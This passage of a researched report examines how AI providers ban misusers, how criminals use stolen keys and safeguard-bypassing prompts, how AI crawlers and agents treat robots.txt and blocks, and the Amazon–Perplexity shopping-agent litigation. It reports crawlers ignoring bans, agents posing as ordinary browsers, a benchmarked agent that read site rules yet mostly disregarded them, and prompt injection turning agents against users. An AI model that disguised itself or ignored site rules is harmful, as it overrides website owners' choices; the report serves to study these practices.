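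Stricter filters would also turn away people who need the model for protection, because a filter that refused anything resembling a scam message would refuse many people asking whether they had received one. According to Mint, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated that total. Its June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two more groups of accounts but gives no new count. The nearest later figure is in CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*, which says OpenAI has studied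 30 influence operations since early 2024. That figure leaves out scams and hacking, so the two numbers can't be used to show a trend.

A network can be one person or a large organisation, and OpenAI often doesn't disclose which. When it banned Russian and Iranian operations in October 2026, it withheld the number of accounts, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

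Anthropic's case studies show what can happen after a ban, but we can't infer from them what usually happens, because the company picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. There are a few dozen case studies at most, whereas Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 alone.

### Three cases

The first case concerns several groups of hackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and data belonging to roughly 200 business customers from a software company. They also stole their victims' AI access keys, and one of them used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

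In one intrusion, these hackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A provider would have to detect such an attacker within hours to prevent the theft, so a ban after three weeks protects only later victims. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the hackers and added measures against future misuse, but it does not report whether any of the hackers returned.

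The second case involves a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. For a month, the activist used Claude only through stolen keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The stolen material included party donor and member records, and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which showed people's political opinions. The activist combined some of this with data from other breaches and published a search service for looking up a political movement's associates by name. Anthropic does not report that the activist returned in this case either, though a return would make little difference to the people already listed in that database.

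In the third case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the supposed singles. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 invented personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep chatting, and the studio hired real people for video calls to reduce suspicion. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so the fraud could be detected only with information from outside the conversation.

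Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including those of its employees, and alerted other AI companies whose models the studio used. Anthropic examined a two-week period, and the apps may have run for much longer. It does not say how much money users lost or whether the studio got new accounts. The studio could probably have done so easily, since it bought most of its access from resellers that supply replacement accounts.

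### Stolen credentials

The activist's case shows a basic limit of account bans. The accounts belonged to the victims, so Anthropic had no offender's account to close and could only cut off the stolen keys. The activist's software found exposed keys and rotated among them, mixing the malicious traffic with the legitimate owners' requests. This mixing also makes it harder to detect stolen credentials by the usual method of looking for a sudden change in an account's behaviour.

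A stolen credential passes identity checks because it belongs to a real customer. That customer may have shown a passport, signed a contract and paid on time for years, and the thief benefits from that record. Anthropic points out that the thief gets cover as well as free computing, because the activity appears to come from the owner.

Criminals can target stricter identity checks. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic tracked sent people to imitation verification pages. The people used their own real documents to complete a real company's identity check, and the group captured the verified session.

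Stolen keys also make quick detection a weaker deterrent. In the earlier example of the $5 account, a ban deterred abuse only if it came within *c*/*v* days, where *c* is the cost of the account and *v* its daily value. A key that a program finds in somebody's published code costs almost nothing, so detection can't realistically be fast enough to make using it unprofitable. A company can still reduce *v* by limiting what each key can do or spend, though this also limits the legitimate owner.

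Revoking a stolen credential helps only if the thief can't steal its replacement. Anthropic describes a fake reseller of AI access whose software stole customers' login details. When a customer reset a compromised account, the software stole the new session too. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers ran a similar scheme, offering discounted access to Claude and selling its customers' stolen credentials to other resellers. The group sent those customers' requests to a different model instead of Claude.

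### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the activities of a group it calls Storm-2139. It alleged that they had used customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's hosted versions of OpenAI's models, and had altered what the services would do. The group then allegedly resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

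The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. They lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

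According to Microsoft, the seizure disrupted the group's service. Members speculated in their chat channels about who had been identified, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Some also posted the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs. The lawsuit clearly frightened some members, which closing an account rarely does. But Microsoft did not trace in its announcement where the group's paying users went, and they could have moved to a similar service.

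A lawsuit has an advantage over a ban because it targets the people and their infrastructure, which takes longer to replace than a stolen key. But lawsuits are slow and expensive. Microsoft took about two months to go from suing unknown persons to naming four of them, and a company could hardly do this for every network it finds.

### Underground AI services

Storm-2139 was part of a larger market in AI services for criminals. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious services built on language models and identified eight underlying models. Some services used models without safeguards. Others used the public services of ordinary AI companies with prompts that got around the safeguards, and the researchers recovered 182 such prompts.

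A service's name is a poor guide to the model it runs on. WormGPT, an early chatbot for criminals, closed in August 2023 after publicity about its maker, but other sellers kept using the name. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Cato Networks (2025) found that one later version ran on Grok, a model hosted by Elon Musk's company xAI, and another on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

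Providers have far less control over the second of these versions than the first, though the two may have seemed much alike to buyers. xAI can cut off a service that sends requests to Grok if it recognises the traffic, but Mistral cannot withdraw a copy of Mixtral that someone runs privately. A successful crackdown on the first type would therefore give customers a reason to move to the second. How much quality they would lose by moving depends on how good open-weight models are.

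Some users have already moved to models that run locally. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it and that the wider effort used Chinese models running on the operators' own machines. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a phone surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's engineering work on Claude but did not affect the system already in use, which ran on local models.

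### Why the newest models are mostly absent

Anthropic reports that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is not enough to establish that stricter access works.

Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected customers, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable, which relies on stronger safeguards. Stricter access therefore cannot explain why Fable is missing from the cases. Timing may explain part of it, because the cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, then suspended it for about two weeks. Criminals may also have had little need for a newer model, since they did a great deal of damage with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The cases also include only misuse that Anthropic both found and considered notable enough to publish.

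The criminal group with the imitation verification pages provides better evidence that restricting access can work. It tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed, though this is only one group and Anthropic is judging its own defences. Meanwhile, the group continued its other attacks using stolen keys to models already on sale.

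The best evidence that safeguards help is the case of a researcher in an unsupported country who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. The safeguards did not shut the researcher out, but they probably made Claude much less useful for this work.

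Anthropic could measure how well the defences work by comparing attempted and successful misuse per thousand accounts on Fable and Opus during the same weeks, but it has not published such a comparison. The result would be imperfect, because people planning crimes may avoid the model they expect to refuse them.

### The missing figures on returns and victims

No AI company appears to publish how many banned offenders return or how its bans affect the offenders' victims, and no independent study seems to have measured either. The evidence on returns consists of individual cases, such as the chikungunya platform. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes another case, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024 and banned again in 2025. The operators had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos, so a ban by OpenAI would not have stopped them entirely.

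A provider could at least publish the minimum number of banned operations that return. If it bans 100 operations in a quarter and recognises 20 of them under new accounts within 90 days, that minimum is 20. The true number is 40 if the provider recognises half of all returning operations, and all 100 if it recognises only a fifth. It could estimate its recognition rate by hiring testers to return after a ban, or by checking its list of banned operations against what other AI companies see. The second method would need few new systems because the companies already share technical indicators with one another.

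Harm to victims is harder to measure because the AI company sees only one part of the crime. OpenAI banned a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose workers seemed to handle hundreds of targets at once and take in thousands of dollars a day. These figures came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them. Such records can be inflated. The Russian operation that OpenAI banned in October 2026 asked ChatGPT to find incidents it could falsely claim credit for, CNA reported. Banks and police have better information on losses, but they usually don't know which model a scammer used or when an AI company banned the scammer.

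It is also unclear how much losing access to a model hurts a scammer. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI thought targeted advertising on social media had been a key driver of engagement. If so, the scammers might lose some translation and fluency without ChatGPT but still find as many victims. The advertising platform would then be the better place to stop them. Losing access could hurt the ShinyHunters hackers much more, since AI agents did nearly all the work in one of their largest thefts.

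## Websites that block AI crawlers and agents

An AI company can close a user's account, but most websites serve pages to anyone without requiring an account or checking identity, so they can judge a visitor only by the information that arrives with each request. Many websites now want to block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically. Some crawlers collect training data, others build search indexes, and a growing number fetch a page when a chatbot's user asks about it.

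A site's operator can ask crawlers to stay away, filter them by name and network address, look for behaviour typical of programs, or check a cryptographic signature on each request.

### Asking crawlers to stay out

The oldest method, from 1994, is robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. The file cannot enforce these rules, so it works only if a crawler fetches it, finds the lines that apply and follows them.

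Early measurements suggested that most large companies' AI crawlers obey websites' bans. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up two websites whose robots.txt files banned AI crawlers. In a later extension of the study, they logged visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers came unprompted, and seven of them obeyed. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, came once without reading the file, but when the researchers asked ChatGPT to visit, it read the file and stayed out. Smaller operators' crawlers obeyed much less often. Of 23 crawlers that outside developers ran for apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never fetched the file and only one fetched and obeyed it.

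In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues logged 130 self-declared bots on their university's websites over 40 days in early 2025. On one busy site, they also tried three increasingly strict robots.txt files, each for two weeks. Average compliance was 62% when the file set a 30-second wait between pages, 31% when it limited most bots to one section, and 26% when it banned most bots completely. The 62% overstates the file's effect, because many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before the rule was added.

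For the complete ban, the researchers scored each bot by the share of its requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to read. The averages are weighted by traffic and hide large differences between companies.

| Crawler | Company | Promises to obey robots.txt | Score under the complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
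| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |

Applebot's score is odd, because Liu and colleagues found that it obeyed robots.txt. It may not have re-read the file after the rules changed. On other sites, Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers re-read robots.txt within a week. They kept each of their test files up for only two weeks, whereas Liu and colleagues watched their sites for six months.

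OpenAI's fetcher has apparently changed since then. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services about pages on websites they controlled, between 15 September and 10 November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no requests for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User, or any they could attribute to the fetcher behind xAI's Grok. They used the companies' programming interfaces, while Liu and colleagues had used the ChatGPT app, which could account for part of the difference. Their sites also allowed all crawlers, so the study shows which fetchers read robots.txt but not whether they would obey a restriction. However, a fetcher that never reads the file can hardly obey it unless it gets the rules from another of the company's crawlers.

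OpenAI says a person initiates each ChatGPT-User visit, so robots.txt "may not apply". This exempts a fast-growing kind of traffic. According to Chen and colleagues, fetches triggered by chatbot users grew more than 15-fold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The exemption also shows how weak a voluntary rule is, since OpenAI could stop following it without anyone's permission.

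Agents that read a site's rules don't always follow them either. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested AI agents on scraping tasks and recorded whether they checked each site's robots.txt and terms of service. In one set of tests, an agent running on GPT fetched robots.txt every time and the terms 83% of the time, but complied in only 14% of cases. When the prompt included a strong legal warning, Claude's rate of checking robots.txt fell from 100% to 1.6%. This drop may not reflect worse conduct, since an agent that declines a task has no reason to check the rules.

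### Filtering by name and address

A site can refuse to serve pages to crawlers instead of relying on them to obey robots.txt. The simplest filter checks the User-Agent header, a line of text in which a browser or crawler identifies itself. Liu and colleagues found that about 14% of the 10,000 most popular websites refused two of Anthropic's crawlers by name in October 2024. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so surveys of robots.txt files miss most of this blocking.

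Cloudflare offers a filter for AI crawlers that customers can switch on with one click. To find out what it covered, researchers sent requests to their own site under more than 600 crawler names. The filter refused 17 AI crawlers but let through Applebot and OpenAI's search crawler. This confirms that it worked against the names on its list, but the researchers did not test it against a crawler that lied about its name.

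At the time, only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites they could classify had switched the filter on. Cloudflare has since begun blocking AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner decides otherwise, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on the company's blog. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) adds that one large network blocks agents by default on pages of new domains that carry advertising. Defaults matter because many owners never change the setting. Liu and colleagues looked at 293 artists whose web host offered a simple button to ban AI crawlers through robots.txt. Only 17% had used it, although 75% of the artists in their survey said they would like to ban AI crawlers.

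Filtering by name also can't separate two uses of the same crawler. Google uses one crawler to gather pages for both its search engine and its AI products. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google supplies about 88% of the visitors referred to sites, so few publishers can block the crawler without losing too many visitors. They can opt out of AI training only through a special line in robots.txt, which works only if Google chooses to respect it.

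More fundamentally, anyone can type any name into the header. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac and sends a median of six requests per question, from addresses spread over more than a thousand networks. In a sample of 100 requests, only 38 came from hosting companies, so a site that blocked every data centre would still admit most of them. When the test site refused a request or reported that a page did not exist, the OpenAI and Anthropic fetchers stopped after one request, while xAI's sent between 4 and 14. xAI's fetcher also sends parallel requests when a page loads normally, so the extra requests may not be an attempt to get around the refusal.

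xAI is not alone in this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found six that explicitly present themselves as Chrome-like browsers and connect from home or local addresses. Some of this may be a side effect of running inside the user's own browser. The effect on a filter is the same either way.

Other programs use the name of a crawler that sites welcome. Kim and colleagues found signs of this for 18 well-known bots, including Googlebot, whose name also appeared on visits from 23 networks other than Google's main one. The numbers were small (33 of Googlebot's 9,103 visits), but the university's own filters had probably already removed many impostors.

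### Getting the page from somebody else

A site that successfully blocked every AI company's crawler could still appear in chatbots' answers. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about people and companies and showed each visitor different details. One crawler might read that a person came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. After two months, the researchers asked chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", they knew which crawler had supplied the page.

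The researchers could trace the source for 18 chatbots in March and April 2026. Ten returned details that the sites had served only to the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or the smaller search engine Brave. In many cases the search engine and the chatbot belonged to different companies, and some of these arrangements were not public. Six chatbots, including Grok and Moonshot's Kimi, returned details served to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers. Kimi's answers matched so many browser names that the researchers suspect it rotates through a list.

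The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and put a complete robots.txt ban on the other ten. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning material from both groups. Search engines and AI companies had already stored the pages, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke the ban. Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others, in some cases for more than a day. Blocking therefore works much better on pages that nobody has copied yet. Seiden and colleagues did not test sites that had banned crawlers since launch.

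A publisher could close the search route by leaving search engines altogether, but it would lose its human readers along with the chatbots.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs a chatbot that answers questions using web pages, of scraping websites that had explicitly blocked it. Perplexity disputed this. Seiden and colleagues cite news coverage of the accusation as an example of an AI company hiding its crawler's identity.

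The independent measurements neither confirm nor refute Cloudflare's charge that Perplexity evaded blocks, because they concern PerplexityBot, the crawler the company openly declares. Kim and colleagues found that a complete ban made no statistically significant difference to PerplexityBot. They list Perplexity as not promising to obey robots.txt, though Liu and colleagues had listed it as promising to do so. This evidence suggests that Perplexity did not take robots.txt very seriously in early 2025.

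In spring 2026, Seiden and colleagues used a method that could have exposed a disguised crawler. They traced Perplexity's answers to PerplexityBot and Google's crawler, and found no generic browser among its sources. Two weeks after the robots.txt ban, they could no longer find details from the sites covered by the ban in Perplexity's answers. Most of the other chatbots they tested behaved worse. But Perplexity had had more than half a year to change its practices by then, and it may treat 20 obscure websites differently from a newspaper.

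Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the matter. It sells protection against unwanted bots, and Weiss and colleagues describe its aim as giving publishers tools that "create scarcity", so that AI companies will pay for content. They call Cloudflare's enforcement far more effective than robots.txt, and each report of a crawler that ignores robots.txt helps to sell the alternative. Nearly 80% of leading AI companies are customers too, by its own count, so it stands to earn from both sides of any deal. On the other hand, it sees vastly more traffic than any university does. Its accusation is worth taking seriously, but it needs checking by somebody who doesn't sell the remedy. (Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent also centres on an agent that did not announce itself.)

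### Looking for behaviour typical of programs

A site can judge visitors by their behavior instead of relying on what they claim to be. Detection software checks the pace of requests, mouse movements and small technical details of the browser, or it presents a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Kim and colleagues note that advances in AI have made CAPTCHAs easy for programs to solve, while people still find them a nuisance.

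There is better academic evidence on the visitors this software wrongly refuses than on the disguised crawlers it catches. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser configurations of the kind researchers use to study the web. Depending on the configuration, 7% to 15% of sites returned a soft block, usually a challenge page in place of the content. The study attributes 82% of these blocks to bot detection, so detection software kept the researchers out of roughly 6% to 12% of sites.

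The software correctly identified these visitors as programs, but they were not the kind most sites want to keep out. Whether a site blocked them depended mainly on its infrastructure provider, not its popularity. As with the shared register in the earlier example of 50 providers, one company's decision determines the outcome for all the websites it serves. Researchers can't make up the loss by sampling more sites of the same rank, and 83% of the web measurement papers the study surveyed don't report the loss. The study did not compare these results with people browsing normally, so it doesn't show how often ordinary visitors are wrongly blocked.

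### How signed requests work

Crawlers and agents can easily fake their names and change their addresses, and identifying them by their behaviour is guesswork. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The leading proposal for using such signatures is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare has promoted. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes Internet technical standards, is working on it, and *terms.txt* (2026) cites a first version of the draft protocol.

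The operator of an agent generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key where websites can find it. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from chosen parts of the request, then attaches the signature and a reference to the public key. The website looks up the public key and uses it to check that the matching private key produced the signature for exactly those parts. If the signed parts include the website's address and a time limit, an eavesdropper can't reuse the signature on another site or after the limit passes.

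The site then applies its own policy, and may admit the agent, slow it down, charge it or refuse it. The signature only identifies the agent and does not oblige the site to admit it.

A valid signature proves that the sender of a request held the private key. If the operator has kept the key safe, impostors can't pose as its agent the way they can pose as Googlebot today. A stolen key, like the stolen accounts in the previous section, would still work until the operator withdrew it.

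The signature doesn't show whether the agent will behave well. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an AI model can respond differently to identical inputs, so even a site that knows which agent is visiting can't be sure how it will act. A malicious web page can also give an agent instructions that make it act against its user, and the agent's next request will still carry a valid signature.

A signature also doesn't necessarily identify the person behind the agent. ChatGPT Agent's signature shows that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, which millions of people could use. A site that wants to exclude one of them has to ask OpenAI for help or block them all. And since anyone can generate a new pair of keys for free, an operator whose key has a bad reputation can switch to a new one. To prevent this, a site must either distrust keys it doesn't know or rely on a register that ties each key to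 a responsible company.

Few agents seem to sign their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only one of its 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, did so. The share of agents' requests that are signed could be much higher, because the index counts products rather than traffic. Adoption may also have grown since, as Cloudflare did not announce its programme for recognising signed agents until 28 August 2025 (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026). No later count seems to be public.

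### How much traffic is non-human

Arguments for identifying agents often begin with figures on automated traffic. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was now non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. They attributed both figures to Cloudflare. The first appears in the blog post by Weiss and colleagues, which draws on Cloudflare's traffic statistics and a presentation to its investors, but the 1,700% figure isn't in the post's text.

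The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* puts bots' share of webpage requests at nearly 58%. That is not their share of all internet traffic. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* explains that Cloudflare counts requests for HTML pages, which leaves out apps, streaming, gaming and email. A crawler that copies a thousand pages therefore counts a thousand times as much as a person who opens one page and watches a two-hour film there.

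"Non-human" also covers much more than AI agents. VPNCentral reports that conventional bots already made more page requests than people did at the start of 2025, and that AI bots averaged only 4.2% of page requests that year. Agents' traffic is growing very fast but is still small. HUMAN Security, another company that sells bot detection, found that agents carrying out tasks in a browser produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, while crawlers collecting training data produced 68%, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

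This distinction is often overlooked. When Cloudflare launched products for the "agentic internet" in July 2026, FutureCIO's *Cloudflare unveils new tools and integrations to help companies adapt* (2026) stated that AI agents now generate more than half of all web requests. None of the traffic figures above supports that claim.

### What to do with unsigned visitors

Signing requests helps an honest agent get in, but a dishonest agent that expects to be refused can omit the signature and identify itself as Chrome. Human visitors don't sign their requests either, so a site can't treat a missing signature as evidence of a bot. The site must either admit unsigned visitors, including evasive agents, or lose nearly all its human readers.

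If a site can't tell human visits from unwanted bots, it does better to admit all unsigned visits than to block them all as long as the bots' share is below *v*/(*v* + *c*), where *v* is what a human visit is worth to the site and *c* is what a bot visit costs it. If a human visit is worth 1 cent and a bot visit costs 0.2 cents in server capacity, the threshold is 83%, so a site where bots made 58% of unsigned visits would still do better to admit them all.

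The result changes if the bot's answer replaces human visits. If the site loses ten human visits for each bot visit, *c* is 10 cents and the site should close once bots exceed about 9%. This calculation assumes that every bot visit does the same damage, which is often wrong. When an AI company stores one copy of an article and uses it to answer many people, the first fetch does most of the harm. Stopping 95% of disguised requests may then help a publisher very little, though it helps a great deal if the publisher mainly wants to keep its servers from overloading.

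Most sites will probably compromise, for example by leaving public articles open and asking for proof only before a visitor logs in or buys something. This would reduce the harm to readers but not remove it. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create friction for people, who may have to prove that they are not AI agents.

Archives and researchers have more to lose, because they use programs openly and often have no alternative. A site can make exceptions for them. Kim and colleagues' university exempted eight crawlers from its strictest rules, including the archive crawler ia_archiver. But someone has to know that an archive exists before they can exempt it. Some archives also serve AI companies. Common Crawl's public collection of web pages, for example, is a source of training data. Liu and colleagues also used it to study how robots.txt had changed over the years.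 They had to leave out sites that returned errors, and think many of these were blocking Common Crawl's crawler or their own.

A small developer can generate a signing key for free, but a website has no particular reason to trust a key it has never seen, and a developer with few users will find it hard to build a reputation if sites refuse its first requests. If sites admit only a short list of well-known signers such as OpenAI, they will block a student's agent even if the student follows the rules carefully. No study seems to have measured how often this happens.

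## Amazon's attempt to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out

Since 2024 Amazon has tried to keep Perplexity's shopping agents out of its customers' accounts. Perplexity agreed to stop but later resumed, Amazon's technical blocks failed, and the one court order Amazon won never took effect. Online shops have an advantage over news sites because customers must log in to buy anything, but a login shows only that the account is genuine, not whether a person or a program is using it.

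### How the agent shops

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the browser loads the page, and the Assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. The Indian Express reported that the Assistant can also log into the customer's account and place orders. Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's own computer, under the customer's own login. Because the customer has willingly given the agent access, fraud checks have no theft to detect.

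Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon accuses Perplexity of breaking the agreement and disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare made a similar accusation about Perplexity's crawler. Amazon tried technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, but neither kept the agent out, and it sued on 4 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), the central charge is that Perplexity committed computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

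### An injunction that never took effect

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court for Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She thought the question was close, but found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's authorisation. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an older case about a company that aggregated social media accounts, to conclude that Amazon's letter had ended any right of access Perplexity could claim through its users, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

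The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, so the injunction did not keep Comet out of Amazon. The pause lasts for the length of the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

At the June hearing, the judges appeared unsure how to describe what an agent does. Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung's suggestion that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

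### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, let Amazon sue only if Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Amazon had shown the loss. The appeal depended on the meaning of "accessed", which the judges took to be entering a computer system.

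The judges first found that Perplexity's own computers did not enter Amazon's, because only the browser on the customer's machine exchanges data with Amazon. Amazon argued that Perplexity was using the Assistant as its tool, since Perplexity's servers direct every step. The judges disagreed. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, explains that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The Assistant could not be the one that entered either, because the law applies to people and companies, so the user was the only remaining candidate.

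The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The same words govern civil suits and prosecutions under this Act, so a ruling for Amazon could have exposed ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed too. That law defines access more broadly, but it still applies only to a person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

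Perplexity won partly because the judges held that its Assistant was a tool, an argument that fits poorly with the company's own publicity. When Amazon threatened to sue, Perplexity replied in a blog post, copied in Sneos' *intelligent reply to Perplexity cofounder blog post* (2025), that software had long been a tool like a wrench but was now "also becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent". The case would have been much harder for Perplexity if an employee had gone into the accounts, because an employee is a person.

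On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left it in place on 10 September.

### What Amazon can still do

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under two computer-crime laws, given the evidence so far about one user-directed agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their disclaimer: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges identified who accesses Amazon's computers, but did not hold that Amazon must let that person use an agent.

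Amazon can therefore still try to block agents technically. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself, so Amazon evidently found another way to recognise at least some of Muse's traffic, though how much it misses is unknown.

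A shop needs no statute to stop serving a program. Amazon lost the use of hacking law against a company whose agent gets past the shop's block. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) is therefore misleading when it sums up the result as agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The difference between blocking agents and taking legal action against their makers matters most to shops that are bad at detecting agents.

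Amazon could also use contract law. In a footnote, the judges said their decision did not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. But those terms bind customers, and Amazon would lose their business if it sued them or closed their accounts. It would prefer to act against Perplexity, and other laws may allow that. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied software that brokers used to grab scarce tickets.

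The suit continues. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. Because employees are people, such a claim avoids the problem that defeated the injunction. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on how Comet connects to Amazon, so a version that connects differently could lead to a different ruling.

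This dependence on technical design could make the agents that are safest in court among the hardest to block. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. An agent that follows this advice reaches the shop from the customer's home connection, which makes it harder to distinguish from the customer.

The August ruling does not settle who, if anyone, would break the Act when an agent shops on nobody's instructions. The judges could attribute the access to a person because a customer had told the Assistant what to do, and they noted that the Assistant could not work wholly independently. Without a customer, and because the agent is not a person in law, a court would have to attribute the access to whoever built or runs the agent, or find that nobody had broken the Act.

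### The case for letting Amazon refuse

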